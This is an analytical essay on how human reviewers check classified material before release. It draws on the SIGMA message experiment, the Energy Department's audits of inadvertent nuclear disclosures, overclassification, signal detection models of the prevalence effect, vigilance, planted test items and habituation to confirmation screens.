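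SIGMA handled messages from unclassified to Top Secret, so it was supposed to follow the rule against writing down. *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) explains that strict enforcement would have made SIGMA very awkward to use. Suppose an officer searched a Secret file for messages about fuel and then wanted to edit an unclassified message that the search had found. Because the search had run at the Secret level, its results counted as Secret, including the message's identifying number. The part of SIGMA that edited unclassified messages could not receive this number without breaking the rule, so the officer would have had to read it off the screen and type it in.

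Instead of making the officer retype the number, SIGMA prompted the officer to press a special key, and a trusted part of the program then passed the number down. Ames and Oestreicher thought this was no riskier than retyping. A malicious program might supply false numbers as a code for something secret, but a person can retype only a little at a time and would probably notice a strange number. They assumed that the user "serves as an effective filter" in both respects. SIGMA kept the limit on quantity by passing down only a small, fixed amount of information for each key press, but noticing a strange number depended on the user looking at the request.

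Landwehr wrote in his 1981 review of secure systems that most users in one experiment confirmed every operation "without understanding or thinking about the implications". In interviews at the end of the experiment, few users understood the security rules or what the confirmation key was for.

Wilson and colleagues suggest three reasons. The system came into use later than planned, and by then the users with the most security training had moved to other posts. The staff all worked in a controlled Top Secret area, so they were less conscious of security than people who deal with uncleared colleagues. They also trusted computers completely to protect classified material, although tests of other systems had shown that trust to be wrong in almost every case.

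The confirmations still limited the size of a leak even when the user did not examine the requests, because a malicious program could pass down only a little information each time. If a file held 1,024 messages, the program could signal 10 bits by choosing which message number to send. An officer who confirmed 100 such requests without looking would let out 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, which is enough for a date and a position but not a war plan.

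### What the users were confirming

Passing down a message number requires little judgement, but SIGMA also required confirmations closer to a guard reviewer's work, in which the user had to judge what the words revealed. When a user lowered the classification of some text, the program cleared the screen and showed the text 19 lines at a time, and the user had to confirm all of it. When a user released a formal message, the user had to confirm that the heading, including the addressees, was unclassified.

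Landwehr's remark does not distinguish these requests from routine ones. Wilson and colleagues report that only a few users objected to reviewing text before downgrading it. The others may have thought the review sensible, or they may have pressed the key ten times to get through a 190-line document without reading it.

Landwehr also gives no figures. The final report has a table of the commands users gave, of which 25% deleted messages and 0.4% released them, but it does not count confirmations or refusals. The table therefore does not show what share of users "most users" was, or whether anyone approved an improper operation. If every request was proper, approving them by habit caused no false releases.

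*Military Message Experiment Final Training Report* (Miller, 1980) describes the SIGMA users as clerks who routed incoming messages, administrative staff who kept files, and officers who acted on the messages. None of them were release officers. Their training began with a lecture of about an hour and a half, followed by lessons at the terminal. A dedicated reviewer should know far more about classification and has no personal stake in the file. A SIGMA user who refused a confirmation was blocking a command they had entered themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about self-release than about review by a second person.

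At the headquarters, the director of operations or his deputy usually had the authority to release formal messages. By the time a message reached them, other officers had agreed on its contents. Wilson and colleagues call release "a fairly routine task" and say that the releaser generally made no changes. Releasing a message on SIGMA took one key press. The lack of changes could mean that releasers were rubber-stamping messages, or that earlier checks had removed the errors.

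Wilson and colleagues judged the security controls tolerable overall, although many users considered the confirmations an unnecessary bother. Tolerability is weak evidence in the system's favour, because pressing a key without thinking takes almost no time, and users can easily tolerate a check like that even if it does not work.

Military and civilian users had already tried the first secure version of Hermes, another system that competed for the experiment. *HERMES Security Design* (Miller, 1979; a different Miller from the author of the training report) reports that they found its confirmations very annoying and too frequent. Users typed most commands at their highest security level, and Hermes had to lower the level of each command before carrying it out. For example, a search for messages with "roses" in the subject produced a list of message numbers and a request to confirm them.

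The designers then changed the system so that users typed commands at the unclassified level and each message had only one classified level. Confirmations became rare. They also considered whether Hermes should request confirmation every time a user finished editing a list of messages, or only if the user's commands had involved a field that might be classified. Asking every time would avoid surprising the user. The argument for asking only when necessary was that surprise would draw attention to a possible violation. Users liked the new design much better, but Miller does not report whether they examined the remaining requests more carefully.

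Many of these confirmation requests existed only because the rule against writing data to a lower classification level also blocks harmless operations. Landwehr thought designers needed a security model that matched applications more closely. With such a model, a system could ask for confirmation mainly when sensitive information might leak.

### Nuclear secrets in declassified records

The Energy Department's audits concern paper and microfilm in a public archive, not files passing between networks. But the original reviewers' task was similar to that of reviewers at a guard. They had to decide whether material from a classified collection could safely go to people without clearances.

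The audits looked for two kinds of nuclear information. Restricted Data includes the design of nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their storage locations, numbers and explosive power. Between 1995 and 2000, the State Department, the armed services and the National Archives released files that contained both kinds. Congress required the Energy Department to report any of this information it found.

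In the first report, the Department of Energy (1999) said it had audited about 948,000 pages and found that agencies had wrongly released documents totalling about 14,890 pages. It knew of one case in which a researcher had clearly obtained and used the information, which concerned nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. Its staff had also stopped the release of about 2,250 other documents that agencies had wrongly declassified.

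The audits continued for years. The Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) covers about 100 million pages, and three of the documents it lists had already reached the internet. Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) summarises the twenty-second report. The table compares the third and twenty-second reports with the twelfth, the twenty-first and the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

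| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Found per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | about 100,000,000 | 840 | 8.4 |
| Twelfth | 1,281,000 | 574 | 448 |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second | over 465,000 | 736 | about 1,580 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 |

The table omits the first report because its figure of 14,890 seems to include every page of the affected documents, even pages with nothing classified on them. Calculated that way, the rate is about 15,700 per million for the first report, 110 for the third and about 3,800 for the twelfth.

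### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate in the table is about 450 times the lowest. The original reviewers may have differed in skill, but the files also differed greatly. An archive box about nuclear weapons tests can produce hundreds of violations, while a box of payroll records will probably produce none. In the twelfth report, the Department of Energy traced 338 of the 489 documents to a single series of Army files from 1950 to 1961, which accounted for 340 of the 574 classified pages.

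The batch with the lowest rate was microfilm. The Department of Energy found nine classified pages in it, on seven reels and one glass slide of records from the Navy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NASA. None of the nine pages was correctly marked.

The auditors also chose some files because they looked risky. In 2001 the department planned to survey the public collections, identify the series most likely to contain nuclear information, and close them until someone could analyse them in detail. The error rate should be higher in such files than in a general survey.

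The thoroughness of the audits may have varied too. The department had 44 auditors at the archives in late 1999. If the same number had read all 100 million pages in the third report in a working year of 2,000 hours, each would have read more than 1,100 pages an hour. The auditors probably judged many files by their subject or by a few documents, so they may have missed scattered secrets that a page-by-page search would have found.

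### Bad markings and untrained reviewers

The department found incorrect or missing markings on 225 of the 288 documents in the third report, 470 of the 489 in the twelfth and 307 of the 515 in the twenty-fifth. A document without the words "Restricted Data" is easy to overlook, especially for a reviewer who does not know what nuclear information looks like.

Faulty markings do not explain every case. The twenty-fifth report lists 137 documents from one series of Army files dating from 1965, and only 20 had faulty markings. The other 117 were apparently marked correctly and still reached the public. The first report also describes whole series with correct markings. Anyone who looked at these documents should have seen the warning, so probably nobody opened some of them. If so, the agencies did not review those documents at all, which is a different problem from a reviewer reading a page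 and misjudging it.

Reviewers' knowledge of the subject probably mattered. None of the wrongly released documents in these reports came from the Energy Department or its predecessors, whose staff would have known the subject best. But the department was auditing other agencies' work, so this is not a fair comparison between its reviewers and theirs.

The department credited training with reducing errors. By the time of the twelfth report, it had taught 1,962 people from other agencies to recognise nuclear information. It compared the 489 documents in that report (about 382 per million pages) with the 45 found in a check of 813,000 newly declassified pages (about 55 per million). However, most of the difference comes from the single series of Army files. Without its 338 documents, the older batch would have had about 118 per million, roughly twice the newer rate. Training and the subjects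 of the newer files may each explain some of the remaining gap.

### Why these figures are not miss rates

The audits covered only what the agencies had released, so they do not show how many classified pages the original reviewers received or what share they missed. For the agencies in the third report, missing 840 classified pages would be an error rate of 8.4% if they had received 10,000, but 84% if they had received 1,000.

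They would also have overlooked some pages themselves. If they found a classified pages, and these were a fraction d of those in the released files, the original reviewers released a/d. If the reviewers had withheld w classified pages, their miss rate would be

(a/d) / (a/d + w).

Suppose the auditors found only half of the classified pages that the reviewers had released (d = 0.5). The reviewers would then have released 1,680 classified pages. Their miss rate would be 15.5% if they withheld 9,160 classified pages, and 91% if they withheld 160. The reports give the number of released classified pages the auditors found (a), but not the share they found (d) or the number of classified pages the reviewers withheld (w).

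The number of violations per million pages also depends on how much harmless material the files contain. Adding a million pages of menus to a million pages of Army files would halve the rate, even if the reviewers were no more careful. The auditors did not choose their batches at random, so the results from one batch can't be applied to the rest of the archive.

The auditors' standard is also in some doubt. They applied the classification guidance in force at the time of the audit, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, quoted by Aftergood, argued that many of the withdrawn documents might have little or no sensitivity. Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable decisions that the department disagreed with. By 2006 the programme had covered 204 million pages and cost nearly $22 million, or almost $8,000 for each of the 2,766 documents it found.

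The audits show that government reviewers let through material that officials considered highly sensitive, and that a second check caught some of it. They don't support an estimate of the share of secrets that reviewers miss.

### Volume and errors

The Information Security Oversight Office supervises classification across the US government. In its 2020 annual report to the president, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the office said that "agencies are making more errors" as the volume of records needing declassification review increases. It also complained that agencies still did this work by hand.

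The quoted statement could mean that errors rise in proportion to volume. An agency that wrongly releases one page in 10,000 will make 100 errors in a million pages and 200 in two million, even if its reviewers are just as careful as before. The statement could also mean that reviewers become less careful when they have more to read, so that errors rise faster than volume. This second possibility is more worrying for a guard with a growing queue, and there is separate laboratory evidence on repetition and time pressure. The statement gives no error rate, so it doesn't show which was happening.

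Landwehr wrote in 1981 that nobody had a useful quantitative measure of how secure a system was. He suggested that one realistic measure would be the rate at which information left the system without authorisation under specified conditions. Measuring that rate for reviewers at a guard would require a test with known violations, which neither the experiment nor the audits included.

### Refusing by habit

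The evidence so far concerns people who approved too much, but officials also have strong reasons to keep too much secret. In *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. Agencies don't have a way to identify employees who overclassify.

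Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, collected officials' estimates of how much classification is unnecessary. A senior defence official under George W. Bush thought that half of it was. Rodney McDaniel, a national security official under Ronald Reagan, thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. These estimates are experienced officials' impressions rather than measurements from a sample of documents, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain they are. But official inquiries since 1956 have repeatedly concluded that too much information is classified.

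Some classification decisions are hard to defend. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks classified until 1958, although the report included an article from a 1916 museum magazine. In 2006 an American diplomat described a wedding in Dagestan, and the paragraph explaining which family holds a reception on which day was marked Confidential.

Most of this overclassification happens when someone writes a document, long before a reviewer considers releasing it. In the 2017 fiscal year, US officials made nearly 50 million "derivative" classification decisions, in which they apply an existing classification to new material. Marking a paragraph Secret takes its author almost no effort, but anyone who later wants to release it has to get it reviewed.

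Reviewers can be overcautious too. Declassification often requires several agencies to examine the same document, which adds to the backlog. When the Energy Department found nine classified pages on microfilm and a slide, the National Archives withdrew all seven reels. At 2,100 pages a reel, that removed about 14,700 pages from public access. Withdrawing whole reels may have been the only practical way to protect the classified pages quickly, but nearly all the withdrawn material was harmless.

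Reviewers who may be blamed for a release therefore do not necessarily review carefully. They can avoid blame by reading every file closely, but refusing anything doubtful is quicker. A guard reviewer has the same incentive, since the law punishes leaks but not delays. However, a colleague is usually waiting for the file and may complain, which gives the guard reviewer a reason to approve it. In the archives, the people waiting are mostly historians, who have much less influence over the reviewer. The SIGMA users were waiting for their own commands, and they approved nearly everything. This comparison is consistent with people drifting towards whichever answer causes them less trouble, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to prove it.

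The two habits may also reinforce each other. Goitein argues that overclassification makes officials lose respect for the system and cut corners in protecting information. Someone who has seen many wedding descriptions marked Confidential may stop taking the marking seriously and then approve a release that needed a closer look. Goitein gives no figures on how often this happens.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 files contained violations. A reviewer who refused every file without reading it would have a miss rate of zero, but would also hold up all 990 safe files. An agency that counted only leaks would consider this a perfect record, even though staff who needed the files might find another way to send them and risk a leak.

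## Why reviewers miss violations that are rare

Even a reviewer who reads every file, instead of approving or refusing by habit, can miss a larger share of the violations when violations are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. They have studied it mainly in people who search images for weapons or tumours, and they usually explain it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence.

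### Evidence and thresholds

A file contains many small clues for the reviewer, such as a place name, an odd column heading or a familiar codename. Signal detection theory represents them as one number, the strength of the evidence that the file contains a violation. Files with violations score higher on average, but some score low because the violation looks innocent, such as a sentence about a radar picking up an aircraft as it crossed the coast. A harmless timetable may score high because it mentions an exercise with a worrying name.

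In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of safe files form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of violations form a curve of the same shape with a higher average, called d′ ("d-prime"), which is the reviewer's sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell violations from safe files, and at d′ = 4 the two curves barely overlap. Sensitivity depends partly on how well the reviewer knows the subject and partly on how thoroughly they look, so a reviewer can raise it by opening the spreadsheet behind a chart.

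The reviewer also needs a threshold, k, and holds every file that scores above it. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false hold rate = Φ(−k).

A higher threshold means fewer false holds and more misses. The careful reviewer in the earlier table, who missed 20% of violations and wrongly held 2% of safe files, has a d′ of about 2.9. A reviewer who is equally good at recognising violations but who demands stronger evidence before holding a file could miss far more of them.

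### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on the prevalence, p, and on what each kind of error costs. Let R be the cost of a false release and H the cost of a false hold. A violation is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a safe file to produce a score of x, so the reviewer should hold a file with that score if

p × R × exp(d′x − d′²/2) > (1 − p) × H.

The left side is proportional to the expected cost of releasing the file, and the right side to the expected cost of holding it. Solving for x gives the threshold at which the two are equal:

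k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)H / (pR)].

The table applies this to a reviewer with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a false release, in false holds | Best threshold | Miss rate | False hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

When half the files contain violations and both errors are equally serious, the natural logarithm of the ratio of safe files to violations is zero, and the threshold lies midway between the average scores of safe files and violations, at 1. At 1% prevalence there are 99 safe files for each violation. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and adding half of that to the threshold raises it from 1 to 3.3. The average violation scores only 2, so the reviewer approves nine out of ten violations.

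This reviewer is neither tired nor careless, and makes as few errors as anyone with the same sensitivity could. Among 1,000 files with 10 violations, the reviewer makes about 9.5 errors, compared with 10 for someone who approves everything unread. When violations are rare and every error counts the same, even an ideal reviewer makes only slightly fewer errors than someone who approves every file.

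Treating a false release as 99 times as bad as a false hold exactly cancels the effect of rarity and brings the miss rate back to 16%. But the reviewer would then hold about 157 of the 990 safe files, and only about one in 20 held files would contain a violation. An organisation that wants this miss rate has to accept those delays and pay someone to sort through the held files.

Better examination avoids that trade-off. With d′ = 4 and both kinds of error weighted equally, the ideal reviewer would miss about 20% of violations at 1% prevalence and wrongly hold fewer than one in 1,000 safe files.

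### The costs a reviewer feels

When a reviewer mistakenly approves a release, the owner of the secret bears most of the harm, but the reviewer decides how much evidence of a violation is enough to hold a release. A reviewer who holds a release by mistake gets a complaint the same afternoon, while most mistaken approvals are probably never discovered.

If a false release is 99 times as bad as a false hold but has only a one in ten chance of being discovered, it is on average 9.9 times as bad for the reviewer. That corresponds to the third row of the table, with a miss rate of 56%. If the chance of discovery is one in 99, the miss rate returns to 90%. Fear of prosecution makes reviewers more inclined to hold, and it is unclear which pressure is stronger at a guard. But reviewers who hear only about their false holds will also conclude from experience that they are too strict.

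Managers could try using rewards to help reviewers catch rare violations. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a laboratory study, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Searching for rare things

In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked whether the searchers had failed to see the targets. After hundreds of pictures without a target, a person might press the "absent" key automatically and notice the target a moment too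 late.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools that each group missed.

| Pictures containing a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed: first answer | Corrections allowed: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
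| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Letting participants correct their responses removed most of the rise in misses, so many of the errors were mistaken key presses. A guard could therefore wait a minute before sending an approved file, so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This would help most with short items. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and someone who has spent 85 minutes on a presentation is unlikely to press the wrong key from momentum. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also found in 2009 that people searching more complicated baggage images still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their responses.

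Some misses also happen because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. After 20 clean slides, a release reviewer might similarly stop checking every object on each slide.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the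 clinic.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Applying the formulas above to these rates gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been less able to see the cancers in the clinic as well as less willing to report them. The clinic figures are consistent with radiologists treating a missed cancer as roughly 80 times worse than a false alarm, yet they still missed nearly a third of the cancers there.

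The rarity of each kind of target matters too. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed results from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Release reviewers who often catch forgotten codenames may therefore miss a dangerous combination of individually harmless figures if such combinations appear only every few years.

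### How far the effect extends

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

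Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. This feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which reminds people how rare targets are. Most guard reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. In some tasks where people sort single items into categories without feedback, the effect reverses, and people include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A release reviewer who sees few real secrets might likewise begin to hold harmless paragraphs, which could be one source of overcaution.

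People can shift their thresholds without feedback if they know that targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The experimenters told them the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of pictures but gave no feedback during the main task. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Guard reviewers also usually know that most submissions are harmless.

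### Rare violations in text

Release reviewers mostly read, and there is less evidence on how rarity affects reading. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), people did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. The security company Kaspersky says there were 33 participants, all students. At 1%, each would have received only three attacks, so a few unlucky choices could have changed the result considerably.

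In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) repeated the test with real emails and a larger set of messages. Fraudulent messages made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total, depending on the group. Misses, thresholds and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that sensitivity fell when fraudulent emails were rare. Their participants were close to guessing throughout three experiments and were overconfident. These results make a prevalence effect in document review plausible, but its size is unknown. A trained reviewer with a classification guide should also have much higher sensitivity than students judging emails.

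If the effect does apply to documents, it matters where a filter is placed. Kaspersky points out that as email filters improve, the messages that get through become more likely to fool the user. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 50 of 1,000 files, including 8 of the 10 violations. If a guard blocks those 50 and sends the other 950 to a reviewer, only two of the files the reviewer sees are violations. With d′ = 2 and equal costs, the ideal reviewer would miss 98% of these violations. If the guard instead sends the reviewer only the 50 flagged files, the prevalence is 16% and the ideal reviewer misses 43%. Both calculations assume that the violations the filter misses are as easy for the reviewer to recognise as those it flags, but the missed ones are probably harder.

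### Long watches

People can also get worse at detecting rare events as a work session goes on. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on long patrols missed echoes. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. The pointer made 12 double jumps in each half hour, or about 0.7% of its movements. Volunteers missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

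Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Rarity can't explain it, because double jumps were equally rare throughout the clock test. The test differs from document review because a double jump is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that in screening tasks, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. Similarly, a document reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph, if they notice the lapse.

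Mackworth's results apply more directly to people who watch live traffic, such as the single operator of FORSCOM Guard. Sawyer found in *Cyber Vigilance* that people performed worse on a cyber-defence task when attacks were rarer and when events arrived faster. Shorter shifts would help with the decline in performance over time, but they would not make violations any less rare.

### Planting known violations

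Airports address rarity directly with threat image projection, a system that adds a picture of a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Many countries require it. If the screener spots the fictitious threat, the system immediately identifies it as a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

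Researchers can measure the miss rate with test items, which is how Evans and colleagues obtained their 30%. The method also works for text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

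Measuring a miss rate reliably takes a fair number of tests. If a team misses 10 of 50 planted files, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly range from about 10% to 30%. Even if the team catches all 50, a true miss rate of 5% is quite possible. Evans's radiologists saw about eight test cases each, far too few to rank the radiologists.

Planted items also make violations seem more common, which should lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging a file. The next table shows how an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, would respond if planted violations were added to the 1,000 files containing 10 real ones and the reviewer couldn't tell planted from real.

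| Planted violations | Apparent prevalence | Real violations missed, out of 10 | Safe files held, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| 42 | 5% | 6.8 | 7 |
| 100 | 10% | 5.4 | 18 |
| 320 | 25% | 3.3 | 60 |
| 980 | 50% | 1.6 | 157 |

A small number of tests therefore helps somewhat, but matching the miss rate at 50% prevalence would nearly double the reviewer's work.

### What trials of planting found

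Becker and colleagues ran four experiments in which students searched for letters. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed very rare. In the third experiment, which tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because the students more often looked at the target.

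In the second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and when all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. Planting forgotten codenames in a guard's queue might therefore not help reviewers spot dangerous combinations of figures. Becker and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose very different letters, and that varied examples from a broad category such as weapons might help people find anything in that category.

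In the fourth experiment, planted targets improved detection even without feedback, so most of the improvement seems to come from targets appearing more common. Feedback still helped, especially with the type of target that the researchers planted less often. This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback can raise thresholds, because feedback on every item shows people how rare targets are, whereas feedback on planted targets alone draws attention only to cases where a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that misleading feedback can work too. An organisation that lied to its reviewers about their errors would risk losing their trust, but it can give them truthful feedback on planted files.

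Epping and colleagues tried a similar method on a commercial app where 290 people classified pictures of blood cells for prizes. A third of the pictures had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on those. Of the other pictures, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback pictures also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the others. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same trade-off in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

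The evidence from airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others, who found that threat detection improved in airports that adopted the projection system compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But governments restrict access to the performance data, so outsiders can't check how much real detection improves. Planting test cases may also be no better than other precautions. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

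### Planted files in a guard's queue

A screener who misses a projected gun lets through a bag with no gun in it, but a reviewer who misses a planted file approves the release of a file that the guard will send unless something stops it. The planted secret should therefore be false. For the radar presentation, a security officer could invent a maximum range, and the owner of the information would have to confirm that releasing it would do no harm. To make scoring clear, reviewers should know in advance that they must hold any statement of the range, even a false one. Otherwise, an expert who knows the true range might recognise the number as wrong and reasonably conclude that it reveals nothing.

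The guard should also block the planted file after approval. A filter that runs after the review could stop any file whose hash is on a list of planted files, provided no step in between rewrites the file. Reviewers must not be able to see the list, because if they could recognise the tests, the results would be weak evidence of how they treat real files.

The guard identifies everyone who submits a file, and a reviewer may call the submitter with a question, so a real officer would have to agree to be named as the submitter and answer as if the planted file were real. Evans and colleagues invented patients' names and record numbers, and blocked the planted cases from any official interpretation. They told radiologists that a case was a test only when someone tried to file a final abnormal report on it. A guard could likewise reveal the test when a reviewer holds a planted file. If the reviewer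 approves the file, the guard could immediately show them what they missed, as Becker and colleagues recommend. The log would need a protected note that the approval was part of a test, so that a later auditor doesn't mistake it for a leak. Evans's radiologists had agreed to take part, and reviewers who could be prosecuted for real mistakes have good reason to want the rules in writing beforehand.

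The planted violations should include hidden objects, indirect statements and combinations of figures, in roughly the forms that real ones take. Some planted files should be clean, to measure false holds. Reviewing 50 planted presentations at 85 minutes each would take about 71 hours. If all 50 contained violations and the reviewer handled 1,000 other files a year, the share of files with violations in the queue would rise from 1% to nearly 6%. The measured miss rate would then apply to a queue with tests in it, and would probably rise again if the tests stopped.

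## How repetition, time pressure and trusted filters turn approval into habit

The rarity of violations can mislead a reviewer who examines every file, but working conditions can also make reviewers examine files less. Reviewers see the same approval screen hundreds of times a week, may have only minutes for each file, and usually receive files that software has already checked.

### Seeing the same screen again

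Habituation is psychologists' term for responding less to something as it is repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) examines how it affects people who see computer warnings. An appendix to the paper distinguishes habituation from habit, an action that a familiar cue triggers automatically. A reviewer who no longer takes in the words on the approval screen is habituated to them, while one who clicks "approve" as soon as the screen appears has a habit. The SIGMA users who confirmed every operation without thinking may have had both problems.

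Habits can carry over from one kind of screen to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licences before. *The Fog of Warnings* reports similar carry-over from everyday notifications to security warnings, even when people can tell the two apart. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked distinct or had to be answered in a different way. A guard's release screen should therefore not resemble an everyday prompt, such as one asking whether to save a document.

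Vance and colleagues measured habituation by scanning the brains of 15 people as they rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day for five consecutive days. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for the half of the warnings that kept changing their appearance, for example by turning red or wobbling. Looking less does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, though, since someone who has already read a warning has less need to read it again.

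The same researchers then tested decisions. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students were told to reject any app that wanted one of four things, such as permission to delete their photos. At the start, they rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

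The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those warnings contained a forbidden permission, so neither a heavy workload nor the rarity of forbidden permissions explains the decline. Some students may have noticed that installing a forbidden app did them no harm, but that would not explain why a changing design helped. The benefit was partial, and three weeks is too short to show whether new designs would still help someone who has reviewed files for years.

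### Making people respond to the text

A prompt can also require people to do something with the important text before they can proceed. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs. One revealed the text gradually over four seconds and disabled the risky button until it had finished. Another required people to sweep the mouse across the text, and a third made them retype it. In one test, a dialog box prompted people to install software from "Miicr0s0ft", spelled with zeros. The best designs cut the share of people who chose the risky option by up to half.

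The researchers also showed people the same harmless box many times, then changed one line to an instruction to click "no". Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of harmless boxes in a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of this experiment in *Replication* (2019). The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues report.

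| Harmless boxes seen first | Ordinary box, 2014 | Mouse sweep, 2014 | Ordinary box, 2019 | Mouse sweep, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
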